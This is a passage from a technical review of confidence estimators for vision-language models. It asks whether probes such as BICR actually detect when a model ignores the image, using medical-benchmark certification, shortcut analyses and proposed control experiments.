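BICR's lead is no larger on image-invariant answers, although this comparison is approximate because the two analyses averaged the random seeds differently. BICR is therefore better calibrated in general, and its 31 wins do not show that it detects when a model ignored the image.

BICR's mean confidence on confidently wrong answers was lower than P(I Know)'s on all five models, by 0.06 to 0.18. Every answer in this group is wrong, so an estimator can do better just by giving lower scores overall. BICR's scores were also lower on image-invariant answers as a whole, by 0.07 to 0.12. On Qwen3-VL, the gap was 0.18 on the confidently wrong answers and 0.12 on all the image-invariant ones, so most of it came from a general reduction. On DeepSeek-VL2, the gap was slightly smaller on the confidently wrong answers than on all the image-invariant ones.

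Lowering confidence is also wrong for many image-invariant answers. On Qwen3-VL, 74% of these answers were correct, compared with 66% of the others, and on Gemma-3 the figures were 71% and 59%. Khanmohammadi and colleagues attribute this to questions with standard answers, which a model can get right without the image.

### The same probes on medical questions

Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026), in *Adapt or Calibrate?*, used the same five VLMs to study how many answers to medical questions a hospital could accept without review. They tested nine estimators on SLAKE (radiology), PATH-VQA (pathology) and GMAI-MMBench (multiple-choice questions from many specialties). The probes among them were trained only on the everyday photographs in GQA.

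The researchers split each benchmark in half and used labelled questions from one half to certify a threshold. They tried 100 thresholds and kept the most permissive one for which they could be 95% confident that at most 20% of accepted answers would be wrong. Certified coverage is the share of answers in the other half that score above this threshold, or zero if no threshold passes.

This standard is hard to meet. For a single model, a threshold has to accept at least 39 labelled answers with no errors to pass at the 20% limit, and at least 168 to pass at the 5% limit. No estimator passed at 5% on any benchmark.

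Difficulty that the models share also affects the certificates. All five VLMs answered every question, so their errors were correlated. Treating each answer as independent gave BICR a certified coverage of 26.9% on SLAKE, but the error rate on the test half was then 20.9%, which exceeded the limit. Counting each question once reduced the coverage to 6.0% and the error rate to 9.1%.

The main experiment compared two ways of using 1,000 labelled questions from SLAKE, or 2,500 from either of the other benchmarks. One was to use them all to set a threshold for the GQA-trained probe, and the other was to retrain the probe on half and set the threshold with the rest. As a control, the researchers trained a logistic regression on the words of the question and the benchmark's metadata, with no access to the image, the answer or the hidden states.

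| Score | AUROC: SLAKE | GMAI-MMBench | PATH-VQA | Certified coverage: SLAKE | GMAI-MMBench | PATH-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA-trained BICR | 0.695 | 0.627 | 0.589 | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Question only | 0.786 | 0.688 | 0.782 | 13.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Question plus GQA-trained BICR | 0.813 | 0.705 | 0.795 | 29.2% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Retrained BICR | 0.835 | 0.723 | 0.831 | 37.6% | 9.3% | 11.4% |

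Retraining raised BICR's AUROC on PATH-VQA by 0.24, but the question-only classifier achieves 80% of that gain, so the gain does not by itself show that the probe learned to judge how well the models interpret pathology slides. On each of the other two benchmarks, the classifier achieves about 64% of the gain. PATH-VQA mixes yes/no questions, which the VLMs got right 57% of the time, with open questions, which they got right 18% of the time. A score based only on question type would have an AUROC of 0.70, well above the GQA-trained probe's 0.589.

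Certified coverage is harder to obtain from the question alone, because it requires a group of answers that are nearly all correct, and the type of question seldom identifies such a group. The retrained probe had far higher certified coverage than the question-only classifier, so it must use additional information. Its AUROC was also higher on all three benchmarks, and adding its score to the classifier raised AUROC by 0.034 to 0.058.

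Some of that advantage may come from recognising images seen in training. Every SLAKE test image, and almost every PATH-VQA one, also appears with other questions in the half of the data that supplied the training labels. GMAI-MMBench has only one question per image, so image recognition cannot explain the gain of 0.034 there.

### Confidence when the image makes no difference

The VLMs did use the medical images. When the researchers substituted a black image, the models wrongly answered 61% of the questions they had previously got right. On GMAI-MMBench, accuracy fell to 26.0%, close to the 23.8% expected from guessing.

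To find out whether confidence reflected this, they asked the models 5,000 GMAI-MMBench questions three times, each time with a different unrelated photograph. They called an answer image-invariant only if its full text stayed the same every time. DeepSeek-VL2 had 199 such answers, or 4%, although it had the largest share in the first-token test. The two tests used different datasets and criteria, but the contrast is another reason not to use the first-token figures to rank how much each model uses images. Gemma-3 had only five image-invariant answers, so the main analysis averages the other four models.

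Within each model, the image-invariant answers were less accurate than the others by 1.71 percentage points on average, so a well-calibrated score should be lower on them by about the same amount. Only P(True) fell significantly, by 1.36 points. BICR's confidence was 0.72 points higher, with a 95% interval from 1.65 higher to 0.20 lower. This interval excludes the expected drop, so a shortage of data does not explain the result. SAPLMA and InternalInspector were both about 2 points higher. Retraining on medical questions did not help, and BICR's confidence was then 1.40 points higher. Including Gemma-3's five answers would make P(True)'s result non-significant, but no trained probe would pass in that analysis either.

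P(True) had the lowest average AUROC of the eight estimators in the original five-model comparison, and BICR had the highest. An estimator can therefore predict correctness well without lowering its confidence when the model ignores the image, and the reverse is possible.

### How far the two findings conflict

The first study found that BICR's probabilities were more accurate than its rivals' on image-invariant answers. The second found that BICR assigned image-invariant answers no lower confidence than other answers from the same models. Both findings can be true because they measure different things, and the studies also used different questions and different definitions of image-invariant.

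The medical result conflicts with the explanation given for the first finding, which was that BICR lowers its confidence when a model's answer does not depend on the image. The Brier scores do not support that explanation either, since BICR's lead is no larger on such answers than on others.

BICR's training suggests why this might happen. The training objective includes a ranking term, which pushes the probe to give lower confidence when a black image replaces the real one. A score based on the question alone cannot satisfy this term, because the question is the same in both cases. But the probe could satisfy it by learning to recognise black images, which would be rare in normal use. That would not help it detect when a model answers without using a normal photograph.

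The ranking term seems to improve predictions of correctness, since removing it lowered BICR's average AUROC from 78.6 to 75.3. However, the size of the effect is uncertain. BICR's training adds one other term besides the ranking term. Without either, BICR should be almost the same as P(I Know), yet it scored 75.3 and P(I Know) scored 76.6. Differences in tuning may therefore account for part of the drop.

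### Consistency as a shared shortcut

Estimators can also share a shortcut that comes from the model's own behaviour. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) trained ten language models to predict, before answering text-only multiple-choice questions, the probability they would give to the correct option. After training, the predicted and actual probabilities had a correlation of 0.73 on held-out topics, compared with 0.04 for the confidence the models stated before training.

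The researchers then checked whether the predictions were closer to accuracy or to output consistency, which measures how strongly a model favours one option, whether or not it is correct. With $H$ as the entropy over the $M$ options, output consistency is:

$$\mathrm{Con} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}$$

If a model gives 0.97 to a wrong option and 0.01 to each of the other three, its accuracy is 0.01 but its consistency is 0.88.

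On science and medical questions, where the test topics differed from the training topics, confidence correlated more closely with consistency than with accuracy, by 0.12 on average. On arithmetic, where the test questions resembled the training questions, the correlation with accuracy was higher by 0.27. When Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, the correlation with consistency was again higher, by 0.14. The models had learned to estimate their accuracy on familiar kinds of question, but only the link between confidence and consistency carried over to new subjects.

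A test of these ten models on an unfamiliar dataset could therefore find that confidence training works on all of them, even if every model relies mainly on consistency. Consistency is a useful signal, but it fails on errors a model makes with confidence. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) gives six questions that Qwen3-VL, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B all answered wrongly with a probability above 0.99. Removing the relevant part of the image hardly changed their predictions. A score based on token probabilities would miss these errors on all three models.

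### Stated confidence and the reasoning before it

*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (Yang, Han et al., 2026) examined whether a VLM's stated confidence depends on the reasoning it has just written. The models reasoned about a problem, answered it and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. The researchers then blocked the model's attention to its own reasoning and measured the confidence again. On ten benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, this lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's average confidence by only 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another test, they inserted a single error into the reasoning, the answer or a description of the image, and average confidence again fell by only 0.08.

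Yang and colleagues repeated the tests on a version of Qwen3-VL-8B trained to give better-calibrated confidence. ECE fell from 0.40 to 0.08 and AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.77. But blocking the model's reasoning now raised its confidence by 0.02, so the score no longer benefited from the reasoning despite the better metrics. They suggest that such a model may learn how often it is right at each level of difficulty. They did not test this directly, but a question-only baseline would be a good way to do so.

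InternVL3.5-8B gave similar results, with drops of 0.05 and 0.07. As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, it also has a Qwen3 backbone, so its agreement with Qwen3-VL adds little evidence about other language models.

### Whether scores respond to damaged inputs

If an estimator does use the image and the question, its uncertainty should rise when either becomes less clear. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-UQBench*, tested this with seven kinds of image edit, such as blur and noise, five kinds of question edit, and three edits meant to create a mismatch between the two. With $U$ as the uncertainty score, their uncertainty reflection rate is the share of the $n$ inputs on which the score rises:

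$$\mathrm{URR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\bigl[U_i^{\text{edited}} > U_i^{\text{clean}}\bigr]$$

Sampling new answers to an unchanged input also changes the score, so they compared each rate with the rate from resampling alone. Across three scores based on sampled answers and four VLMs, the rate exceeded the resampling rate in 117 of 168 settings with image edits, 61 of 120 with question edits and 16 of 40 with mismatches. The mismatch edits may have been too weak. When Wang and colleagues edited questions about artificial scenes so that several objects fitted the description, the scores on the two models they tested did respond.

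A score can respond to damage without identifying the errors that result. The change in uncertainty only weakly separated edits that turned a right answer into a wrong one from the other edits, with a median AUROC of 0.60.

Answer length was a shortcut in this benchmark. In one test, estimators had to distinguish 150 clear photographs taken by blind people from 150 poor ones. Several VLMs often refused to answer questions about the poor photographs, and refusals differ in length from ordinary answers.

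| Model | Refusals on poor photographs | AUROC of answer length alone | AUROC of best sampling-based score after controlling for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 71% | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 27% | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 8% | 0.50 | 0.85 |

If the panel contained only Gemma and Gemini models, a score could appear to detect poor images on every model while mostly detecting refusals. Including InternVL3.5-8B would reveal this, because it rarely refuses. A varied panel can therefore reveal a shortcut only if at least one model lacks it.

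Wang and colleagues also provide an outside test of BICR on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. BICR's AUROC was 0.90 for detecting poor images, 0.89 for unclear questions and 0.54 for mismatches between image and question. Without the ranking term, the figures were 0.86, 0.87 and 0.51. Each AUROC has a margin of error of 0.04 to 0.07, so these results cannot establish that the ranking term makes BICR more sensitive to image problems in particular.

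### Controls to run on every model

These results suggest four controls for a method that its developers describe as general:

| Control | What a method should show on each model | Failure it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Question-only baseline | It ranks answers better than a classifier that receives only the question | Recognising hard questions, datasets or question formats |
| Image swap | Its confidence is suitably low when the model gives the same answer to images that require different ones | Being insensitive to whether the model used the image |
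| Held-out datasets | It still beats a simple score such as entropy on datasets absent from training | Learning how accurate the model is on familiar topics |
| Ablation of the claimed signal | It loses its advantage when the signal is removed and both versions receive the same tuning | Crediting the signal with a gain from tuning or another component |

The question-only classifier should be trained on the same labels as the estimator. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* argues that a probe is evidence of information inside a model only to the extent that it beats such a baseline, and notes that probing studies usually omit it. If the estimator takes the finished answer as input, the baseline should also use answer length and whether the answer is a refusal.

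A stricter test compares right and wrong answers to the same question, so that recognising hard questions cannot help. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) does this for a text-only model. Across questions, the model's hidden states added little to a baseline that included question difficulty, but they still separated right from wrong answers to the same question. BICR and P(I Know) could not pass this test, because they read the hidden state before the model answers and so give every answer to the same image and question the same score.

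Swapping in a random image is a poor choice because the correct answer may not change. VQAv2, a set of questions about everyday photographs, pairs many questions with two similar images that have different correct answers. If a VLM gives the same answer for both images, at most one can be right, so the average confidence over such pairs should be no higher than 0.5. An estimator that judged only how easy the question was might give both answers a confidence of 0.9.

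The held-out datasets should include some that differ greatly from the training data. In the medical study, GQA-trained BICR had a higher AUROC than average token entropy on SLAKE (0.695 against 0.658), a nearly equal one on GMAI-MMBench (0.627 against 0.625) and a lower one on PATH-VQA (0.589 against 0.653). Testing on SLAKE alone would have suggested that BICR keeps its advantage over entropy on medical images.

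An ablation should measure the property that the developers claim. If a training term is supposed to make an estimator sensitive to image use, removing it should worsen the image-swap result as well as the AUROC. BICR's published ablation reports only calibration and discrimination, so it supports the claim that the ranking term improves confidence scores, but not the developers' explanation of how.
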